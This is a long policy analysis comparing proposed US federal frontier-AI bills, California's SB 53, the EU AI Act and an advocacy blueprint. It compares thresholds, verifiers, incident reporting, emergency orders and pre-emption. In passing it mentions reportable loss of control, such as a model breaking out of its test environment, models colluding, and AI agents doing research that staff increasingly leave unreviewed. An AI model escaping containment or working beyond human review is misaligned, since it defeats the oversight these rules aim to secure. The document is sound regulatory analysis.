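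Google's parent, Alphabet, reported about $350 billion of revenue for 2024, which falls entirely within the 36 months before December 2026. That revenue is 70 times the amount needed for the top tier. Alphabet also spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, so it would meet the $10 billion test in that year alone if a little over a fifth of that spending went to AI. Google is therefore almost certainly a very large frontier developer, provided that it has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. If none of its models exceeded that figure, it would have no duties under the bill.

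The financial tests are well designed in several ways. The lower revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in California, so a well-funded startup would need only modest sales to count as large, though one with no sales would still escape the heavier duties. The lower spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of the $1 billion that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

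The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would also keep a company covered after it cuts its budget. If a developer spent $1.2 billion in 2026 and then cut back sharply, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would no longer cover it in 2028, but its 36-month total under the Act would stay above $1 billion throughout that year. The government would apply the tests on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier mid-year.

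The bill counts money that a company has "paid or incurred", even if its accountants spread the cost over several years. If a developer buys $1.2 billion of chips for AI development, the full amount counts immediately. Spending on security and evaluation also counts, but at these amounts that is unlikely to discourage testing.

The definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly. This looks like a drafting error, but it could let a developer leave its parent's revenue and spending out of the totals.

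### Sorting the bill's duties

Many of the duties resemble those in California and Illinois. The table groups the duties by tier and by what they cover. Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Duty or power | Developers covered | What it covers | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Each new or substantially modified frontier model, at release | Model |
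| Incident report, within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | Incidents involving any of its frontier models | Company, mostly |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | Large and very large | The company's methods, its controls and whether it follows its framework | Company |
| Ownership statement | Large and very large | The company's owners, offices and contacts | Company |
| Summary of risk from internal use, usually every three months | Large and very large | The company's own use of its frontier models | Company |
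| Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large | The adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | Company, though the standard is about models |
| Emergency order | Any frontier developer | Development, release or internal use of a particular model | Model |

A frontier developer would have to publish a new transparency report when it makes a "substantial modification" to a model. The term covers significant changes in how the company deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This could include some scaffold changes that the EU's one-third rule does not cover. The term's scope would depend largely on more precise criteria, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

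The bill's list of reportable incidents is broader than California's. It includes loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody gets hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but a model that breaks out of its test environment is an obvious candidate. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a large developer that went 60 days without publishing a framework could owe $60 million.

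The main addition is the *independent verification organization*, a private body that the Under Secretary would license to assess very large developers. The ordinary yearly audit checks whether a company follows its framework, while the verifier would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough. It would have access to records, staff and systems, and would assess internal use as well as released models.

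The verifier must report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is adequate. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must file a further report within a week. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after an incident or a significant change in the company's operations, even if there is no new model.

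This is close to what a bank examiner does, but the verifier's standard is still about models. A frontier model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would object to a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale whatever the benefits, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk.

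The bill also sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice. A developer could meet its filing duties by refusing every recommendation on time. The licensing rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might let the Under Secretary close this gap. Otherwise the government's strongest response would be an emergency order, which requires a present or impending catastrophic risk. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found its problems but failed to get them fixed, so how the bill enforces recommendations deserves more attention than its access rules.

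Very large developers must hire a verifier starting one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organization with capacity to take on the work. If no organization qualifies, very large developers have only the same duties as large ones.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. The company could ask for a hearing within the department, but until a final order was issued, courts could lift a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

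These orders apply to models, but they also extend to models derived from the restricted one. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers versions that anyone bound by it makes by changing the weights, including by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. If a company distilled a dangerous model into one needing only 10^24 operations, the new model would still be covered. This is one of the few places where the bill applies to models below 10^26 operations, and it does so only after something has gone badly wrong.

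An order could stop a developer from using a named model in its research, which the 30-day preview could not do. But an order could not require a company to slow its research overall. If five models below the threshold were together doubling the pace of that research, none of them would be a frontier model, so the Secretary could not suspend any of them.

The bill would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. Whether this would have prevented the June directive against Anthropic depends on the directive's grounds. A directive based mainly on keeping technology from foreigners might still be lawful, so officials who wanted to avoid the new procedure would have a reason to describe their concerns that way.

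### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary must review all the thresholds, both compute and dollar amounts, at least every two years, and may raise but not lower them. Raising the dollar amounts makes sense, since inflation and growing budgets would otherwise bring smaller companies under the bill. The bill seems to treat compute the same way, as a number that legislatures must raise to keep up with the frontier.

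That was a common expectation in 2024, but Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests the opposite. The criteria for the review include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. However, an Under Secretary who concluded that dangerous models now took 3 × 10^25 operations could only say so in the published review. Congress would have to change the law to lower the threshold, whereas the European Commission can lower its own.

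The order of the tests also matters. A large developer must first be a frontier developer, so the spending tests apply only to companies with a model above 10^26 operations. Spending then determines how many duties a covered company has, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted it to determine whether a company was covered at all. The hypothetical laboratory that spends $6 billion a year but has trained every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. The startup with no revenue and one model above that threshold would have transparency and incident-reporting duties.

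For now, the leading American developers have probably all trained at least one model above the threshold, and a company that has done so remains a frontier developer afterwards. The weakness is more likely to be in the coverage of their other models. A developer's framework must apply to each of its frontier models, and transparency reports are required only for those models. As under SB 53, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would have needed no report, even if the company had a licensed verifier on site. A verifier reviewing general governance might notice a problem with a smaller model, but the standard it must apply covers only frontier models.

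Lawmakers could fix this and still use the model as a trigger. Once a company is in a higher tier, its framework and reports could cover every general-purpose model it develops, perhaps with lighter requirements for models that are clearly weaker than those already assessed. Allowing the Under Secretary to raise or lower the compute figure would help with companies that never enter the tiers.

In October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act as the main AI safety bill before Congress. The bill is not yet law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

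### Examiners and a view of automated research

In August, the advocacy group ARI published a blueprint that uses a similar trigger but proposes a more active regulator. It would cover any developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The hypothetical startup would have all of the scheme's duties if it spent at least a third of its $300 million budget on training. The laboratory would again have no duties.

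Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the blueprint would have the regulator adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle as it becomes a worse guide to capability, and eventually adopt a definition based on capability. It applies a one-way rule to safety standards instead, so each new set must protect the public at least as well as the last, though the technical requirements could change as safety research improved. A one-way rule makes more sense for safety standards than for a compute threshold, because companies could lobby officials to relax the standards, while a threshold that officials cannot lower may stop identifying the right models.

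Every developer's framework would have to meet the federal standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act beyond their developers' control. The duties would apply to a model whether customers or the company's own staff were using it.

Government employees would do the checking from the start. One team would test models, and another would examine the company's safety practices, like the Federal Reserve's standing teams at the largest banks. ARI reasonably wants both because testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners can find that the company never ran the tests. Private verifiers might later take over much of the checking that companies follow their frameworks, but the government would always decide whether the frameworks were adequate.

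This avoids the FRONTIER Act's dependence on a market that barely exists. It also requires the government to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they examine, so it needs the dedicated funding and special hiring powers in the blueprint. The two proposals also differ on liability. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. ARI would give private verifiers limited protection while government examiners did the same checks, then reduce that protection once the public relied mainly on the private verifiers.

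The most distinctive part would require companies to tell the government every quarter how far AI is automating their research. ARI borrows the idea from securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and to announce important events between them. Developers would report figures that an outsider can audit, including the share of computing that autonomous systems use for each kind of research and the share of those systems' output that people review. They would have to file again within four business days of a material change.

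Suppose a company's AI agents produce 1,000 pieces of experimental code in March, and staff review 20% of them, or 200. In June the agents produce 3,000 pieces and staff review 5%, or 150. The models may be unchanged and may have passed all their tests, but the unreviewed work has risen from 800 pieces to 2,850. A regulator who received only model evaluations would have no reason to notice the increase.

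No other proposal here comes as close to measuring the pace of research across a company, but measuring that pace would not by itself limit it. Each company's framework would have to set thresholds for automated research and say what the company would do on reaching them. ARI says that findings could lead to closer reporting or influence the next standards. How much the scheme slowed companies down would depend on those standards. The blueprint also includes an emergency power to halt development or internal use, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court for an extension.

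The blueprint is still a proposal, and ARI says its position on any bill will depend on the exact wording. The scheme in the blueprint would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. The bill grew out of the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, which The Next Web covered at the time in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Critics thought the draft delivered much less than such a headline suggested. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

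The draft's reported compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. David Sacks complained that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Digital Applied's *Anthropic’s AI Policy Blueprint* (2026) reports that the June framework used the same figure for mandatory outside testing.

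*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈玉立, 2026) explains that the framework also had a company test, which limited it to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year. It estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would qualify. If the draft keeps that test, Sacks's worry is mostly misplaced, because a startup that trained a model just over the compute threshold for about $10 million would remain exempt. He has a strong point if the draft relies on compute alone.

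The framework's combination of tests would fit the evidence on compute better than the FRONTIER Act's. It would cover the laboratory if any of its models had used more than 10^25 operations, because the laboratory easily meets the company test. It would not cover the startup, which spends too little and sells nothing.

Most of the criticism was about enforcement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or federal standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law whenever the rules became outdated.

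The draft also makes it hard to stop a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. According to 陈玉立, no publicly known AI incident would have qualified. Commerce would also have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

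In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse but can't be so hard to invoke that nobody ever uses it. He compares the procedure to existing laws on urgent dangers at work, and says that the damage thresholds came from California law and probably need another look. Mowshowitz answers that a workplace accident does limited harm, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He adds that under the workplace laws a court can act before the employer has had notice.

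The disagreement is partly about speed and partly about who is harmed by a mistake. A developer loses some revenue if the government wrongly suspends its model for three days, but the losses could be far greater if a court takes three weeks to stop a model that is already causing harm. That favours letting officials act first and making them go to court soon afterwards, as in ARI's 72-hour rule. Anthropic recently went through an abrupt suspension and has good reason to want judicial review, but it could have that review without requiring a judge's approval in advance.

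Hashim says the draft does improve on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. Tests of a single model are least informative in these areas, so Congress could usefully borrow those provisions while rejecting the draft's enforcement rules.

Cimino promised revisions, and in December Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said some congressional offices had asked for the legislative text, that he had not read it, and that the team that wrote it had exceeded its task. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) lists five measures that he says the company will now support: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators inside companies with employee-like access,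 waiting periods to slow self-improving AI research, and delays to releases on safety grounds. The waiting periods would be the biggest change from the draft, because they would limit how a company does research as well as what it may release. As of early December these were statements of support, and the revised bill had not appeared.

### What would happen to state law

A federal statute can *pre-empt* state laws, which means states may no longer enforce them. Pre-emption could matter as much as the duties a federal statute would impose, since only states have binding rules on frontier AI so far.

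The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply general laws that do not single out developers.

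Some state measures would probably survive the bill. California's whistleblower protections do not seem to fall within any of its three areas, and the bill contains no such protections. A state cap on automated research might also survive, because a cap is neither a disclosure nor an audit. The independent testing requirement recommended in California would almost certainly be preempted. Courts would have to decide how far the word "new" protects laws already in force, though the sponsors' summary leaves little doubt about their intentions.

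The pre-emption clause also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size, while the bill's federal duties apply only to companies with a model above 10^26 operations. A state could not require the invented laboratory to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, and no federal rule would require it either. A state legislature that wanted to cover smaller developers after another gain in efficiency would have to wait for Congress to act. Limiting pre-emption to the companies and models that the federal duties cover would close this gap.

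Other proposals give states a larger role. OpenAI's plan of 2 June, as Khan describes it, calls for a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into a federal one. ARI would let a company satisfy a state requirement by obeying the federal rule, but only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could always set stricter rules. Companies would then have to comply with stricter rules in several states, a burden that supporters of pre-emption want to avoid, but weak federal standards could not override stronger state ones.

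Anthropic's position on state rules has changed. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company wanted them to remain unless Congress passed rules at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. The October draft would have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim says it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of the AI auditing organisation AVERI argued that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least let a federal regulator update the federal ones.

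Stanciuc reports that Cimino called the wording "not precise enough" and said the revision would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Amodei has since said that federal rules should mainly be a minimum. Making them a minimum would require more than clearer wording, because a state can't add to federal disclosure or audit requirements if the same statute forbids it to legislate on either.

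## Six test situations applied to each set of rules

The rules differ in their triggers, duties and deadlines, so they are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on AI research and earns $10 billion. It has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU code. SB 53, the EU Act, the FRONTIER Act and the ARI blueprint would all place their heaviest duties on this company, and a $1 billion spending trigger would cover it.

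Most of the six situations concern this developer. Situation 2 concerns a rival with the same budget that has kept every model below 10^26 operations, and situation 6 concerns a small startup. The model in situation 4 took more than 10^26 operations to train. Situation 5 is a failure that involves no particular model. It has two versions, a stolen training method and an abolished safety committee, and each has its own row.

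The section numbers for SB 53 come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the section numbers for the FRONTIER Act come from the bill as introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The measures and appendices come from the EU code by Samwald and colleagues. The ARI blueprint has no numbered sections, so the table gives its headings. The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted contains no duties, so its column shows only whether it covers the company.

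| Situation | SB 53 | EU Act and code | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint | $1 billion trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Developer releases a highly capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Model exempt (§ 22757.11(i)); no report at release | Applies (Art. 51); full assessment before release, Model Report by release (Measures 1.2, 7.7) | Model exempt (§ 2(12)); no report at release | Probably exempt until the regulator lowers the threshold ("A covered developer") | Covered |
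| 2. Rival spends billions but has no model above 10^26 | No duties (§ 22757.11(h)) | Applies if a model exceeds 10^25 (Art. 51); otherwise basic duties (Arts. 53, 54) | No duties (§ 2(11), (15), (22)) | No duties ("A covered developer") | Covered |
| 3. Developer runs hundreds of small models as one system | Probably exempt (§ 22757.11(b), (i)) | Applies if one of them is an upper-tier model, whose assessment must consider the others (App. 1.3.3) | No report; Commerce may order a special assessment at any time (§ 5(h)(3)) | Quarterly filings if the system does AI research ("Transparency"); otherwise unclear | Covered |
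| 4. Developer uses a powerful model only internally | Risk summary, usually every three months (§ 22757.12(d)) | Disputed; if the Act applies, lighter tests during use and a full report only at release (Measures 1.2, 7.7) | Risk summary, usually every three months (§ 4(g)(2)); verifier's report at least every six (§ 5(b), (f)) | Standards and examination apply from internal use ("A covered developer") | Covered |
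| 5a. Someone steals a training method | No report (§ 22757.11(d)) | Doubtful; report within five days if the duty applies (Measure 9.3) | No report (§ 2(7)) | Unclear; prompt report if it is a "safety incident" ("Assurance") | Covered |
| 5b. Developer quietly abolishes its safety committee | Publication within 30 days if this changes the framework (§ 22757.12(b)(2)) | Revised framework to the AI Office within five business days of approval (Measures 1.3, 1.4) | Justification within 30 days if this changes the framework (§ 4(b)(2)); yearly audit (§ 4(c)) | Examiners may find it at any time ("Assurance") | Covered |
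| 6. Startup builds a powerful system on the developer's model | Exempt if it trains nothing; disputed if it fine-tunes (§ 22757.11(h), (i)) | No model duties unless it significantly changes the model (Commission guidelines) | As under SB 53 (§ 2(11), (12)) | Exempt ("A covered developer") | Startup not covered |

### Releasing a model below the threshold

Under California's law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer can release its new model without publishing anything about it if training took 5 × 10^25 operations in total. Both texts add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. If the developer spent 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning for an older model that had taken 8 × 10^25, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, and a transparency report is due at release even though the latest run alone would not require one.

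The EU code applies to the same model and adjusts some duties to its capabilities. Under Appendix 2, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed only if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and creates no materially different way for harm to happen. The developer can then skip outside evaluations and the public summary. A cheap copy of last year's best model would probably qualify, while a model that advanced the frontier with 5 × 10^25 operations would not. The American texts have no such test for a covered developer's smaller models, which are exempt regardless of capability.

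ARI's standards apply to "covered AI models", a phrase its blueprint doesn't define. If the phrase means frontier models, the new model is exempt until the regulator next reviews the threshold.

### Whether a system can count as one model

A system of small models could arguably exceed SB 53's threshold, even though each model is far below the 10^26 operations used in American thresholds. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to produce outputs from its inputs, which sounds more like a definition of a system. California's attorney general could argue that 300 different models working together are one model. If each took 5 × 10^23 operations to train, the total would be 300 × 5 × 10^23 = 1.5 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the system used 300 copies of one model, the total would be only 5 × 10^23, since the developer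 trained it once.

The developer would probably win this argument. The statute elsewhere refers to a frontier model "in combination with other software", which suggests the legislature thought of the model as one component. The attorney general's reading would also make it very hard for a company to know whether it was covered, because that could change whenever an engineer connected another tool. The House drafters took their definition of an AI model from a 2020 statute, so the argument under the federal bill would depend on that statute's wording.

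The result is different if even one of the models is a frontier model, for example the lead agent. Both American texts exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to it. A lead agent that planned a cyberattack and handed the steps to small models would surely have contributed materially, so the developer's framework would have to address that risk.

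In Europe, the code rules out treating a system as a model, but it lists interactions between models, even "colluding", as possible sources of risk. In its glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. If the developer made its 300 small models by fine-tuning one upper-tier model, it would have to consider them together. If it trained 300 unrelated small models, the code would not apply unless the Commission designated one of them.

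The FRONTIER Act's special assessment is a useful fallback here, because Commerce could order one for a very large developer's new system even if no single model had changed much. However, someone would have to tell Commerce that the system existed.

### How much the internal-use summaries would contain

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both call for summaries of risk from internal use, but their wording differs subtly. California requires a summary of "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that made none in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to send. The company's framework limits this argument, since it must describe how the company assesses such risks, and the company must follow it. But a company whose framework promised only one assessment a year might send only one summary a year.

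The federal bill requires "a summary of an assessment", which is easier to read as a duty to carry out an assessment. It also lets a developer depart from the three-month schedule only if the Under Secretary agrees, whereas a California developer can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state. A California framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the federal one must cover any decision to use it internally.

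These duties also apply only above the compute threshold. If the internal model had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, neither text would require a summary, and ARI's standards would probably not apply either. In Europe the model would be large enough to be covered, and the dispute would be about whether research inside the company counts as putting a model on the market.

### The stolen method and the missing committee

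In California, the theft of a training method falls outside both the definition of a critical safety incident and the cybersecurity duty, because both concern model weights. The FRONTIER Act also limits reportable theft to weights. A verifier at a very large developer reviews governance and risk monitoring, so it could criticise poor protection of research, but its report might come months after the theft.

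The EU code leaves more room for argument. It requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including theft of a model's weights. The glossary extends this to "associated assets" without defining them. A recipe for training a model the company already sells might count, but a method it has not yet used is hard to describe as an asset of any model. The company could also object that the duty applies only when its model's involvement led to the breach, and that no model was involved in a theft by an employee. The Commission could answer that the code plainly covers theft of weights by an outsider, even though the model is only the thing stolen. The code's instruction to interpret it according to its purpose also helps the Commission, but its detailed security measures mostly protect parameters. A cautious company would report the theft of a method behind a current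 model and might reasonably stay silent about an unused one.

ARI's examiners would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm they saw, even if no standard or framework addressed it. A hostile state's theft of a powerful method might qualify. This duty is broader than the others, but it depends on an examiner finding out about the risk.

Whether abolishing the safety committee breaks the rules depends on what the developer has published. If its California framework names the committee, abolishing it without amending the framework is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer promises only suitable governance in the framework, it can argue that nothing material has changed. That argument is harder to make under the federal bill, which defines a material modification to include a significant change in how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The change must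 still be to the framework, however.

The EU's deadline also has a weakness, because the five business days start when the company approves the revised framework, and a company acting quietly might delay the revision. That would break its promise to keep the framework current, but the AI Office might not know. The code does give companies a reason to keep such a committee, because the committee is part of the arrangement that the code presumes to be adequate. A company that abolished it without a replacement would lose that presumption and have to defend its arrangements on their merits.

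None of these rules requires the company to give notice before it abolishes the committee.

### The startup and its supplier

A startup that only writes a scaffold has trained nothing, so no compute threshold applies to it. If it fine-tunes a frontier model, it may meet the thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but Curl identified a dispute over whether the original developer's compute counts. Even if that compute counts, the startup would have only a frontier developer's basic duties until its income and spending grew.

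European lawyers could disagree about a startup that used very little computing to remove a model's safeguards. The startup could cite the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which treats modifiers as providers "only in exceptional circumstances", meaning above the one-third limit. The Commission could reply that the limit only indicates whether a change is significant, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The same paper adds that the startup and the original provider may both have duties. The code allows small companies simpler compliance, such as having one board member do the job of a risk committee.

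The supplier's duties may matter more. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party for use, even if there is only one customer. Access doesn't count as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Suppose a developer lets a startup use an unreleased frontier model to work on open problems in mathematics, much as Anthropic did with Physical Superintelligence. The developer might call this an evaluation, since it learns what the model can do. But if the startup's aim is to prove theorems and publish them, the work looks more like ordinary use, and the report would be due when access began.

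The FRONTIER Act has the same exception. It also lets a developer that keeps a deployment confidential for security reasons delay publishing the report, as long as the Under Secretary has it by the time access begins (§ 4(d)(3)). The report would still be about the model rather than the startup's system.

An emergency order would bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer in the restricted use (§ 8(d)(2)), so the startup could face penalties of up to $10 million a day if it helped keep a suspended model running.

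### Which part of the rule leaves each gap

One way to find the cause of a gap is to change one part of a law and see whether the gap closes, as the next table does for SB 53. The spending trigger replaces the current tests for who owes each duty but leaves the duties unchanged. The wider duties cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, the systems it builds from them, and its research secrets. The last column removes only the compute figure from the law.

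| Gap in SB 53 | $1 billion trigger, same duties | Same trigger, wider duties | Both changes | Compute threshold of 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a 5 × 10^25 model | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Rival with no model above 10^26 | Open in practice | Open | Closed | Closed if it has a model above 10^25 |
| Hundreds of small models | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Stolen training method | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
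| Startup's system | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The spending trigger closes none of these gaps by itself. It achieves very little even for the rival, the case where a compute trigger fails most clearly. The rival would become a covered developer, but the required framework, release reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries all concern frontier models, and it has none. Only the whistleblower provisions, which cover general-purpose models of any size, would have much effect. The ARI blueprint would give a different result, because its quarterly filings on automated research concern the company's work, whatever the size of its models. A company-level trigger is therefore much more useful when the duties also apply at the company level.

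Widening the duties closes more gaps than changing the trigger, and California could widen them without giving up its compute test. This supports the part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case that calls for duties covering a developer's activities as a whole. It also suggests that their intermediate design, with a model trigger and company-wide duties, would provide most of the benefit for developers that already have a frontier model.

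Lowering the compute threshold works surprisingly well for such a simple change, because SB 53 uses the same threshold to decide which companies it covers and which models they must report on. Small developers would owe only the basic duties, since the revenue test would still exempt them from the rest. The improvement might not last, because training is becoming more efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer could match the 5 × 10^25 model with 10^25 operations in about 11 months, and the legislature would have to lower the threshold again.

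Some gaps come from timing instead. Europe's uncertainty about internal use would remain if the Act covered companies based on their spending but its duties still began when a model was placed on the market. A late notice about the safety committee would be just as late under a company-level rule with the same deadline. Lawmakers could fix both gaps without changing the unit of regulation.

Reporting duties also start only when the company learns what happened. In the Google case, Ding copied files for almost a year, so the government might have learned nothing during that time even if Google had been required to report stolen methods within a day. Requirements to protect the research would help sooner.

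None of the sets of rules covers the startup's system, because the startup trains no model and spends too little to meet a company-based threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of ordinary software firms. California could instead place duties on the model's supplier, except where the startup had downloaded the model's weights.
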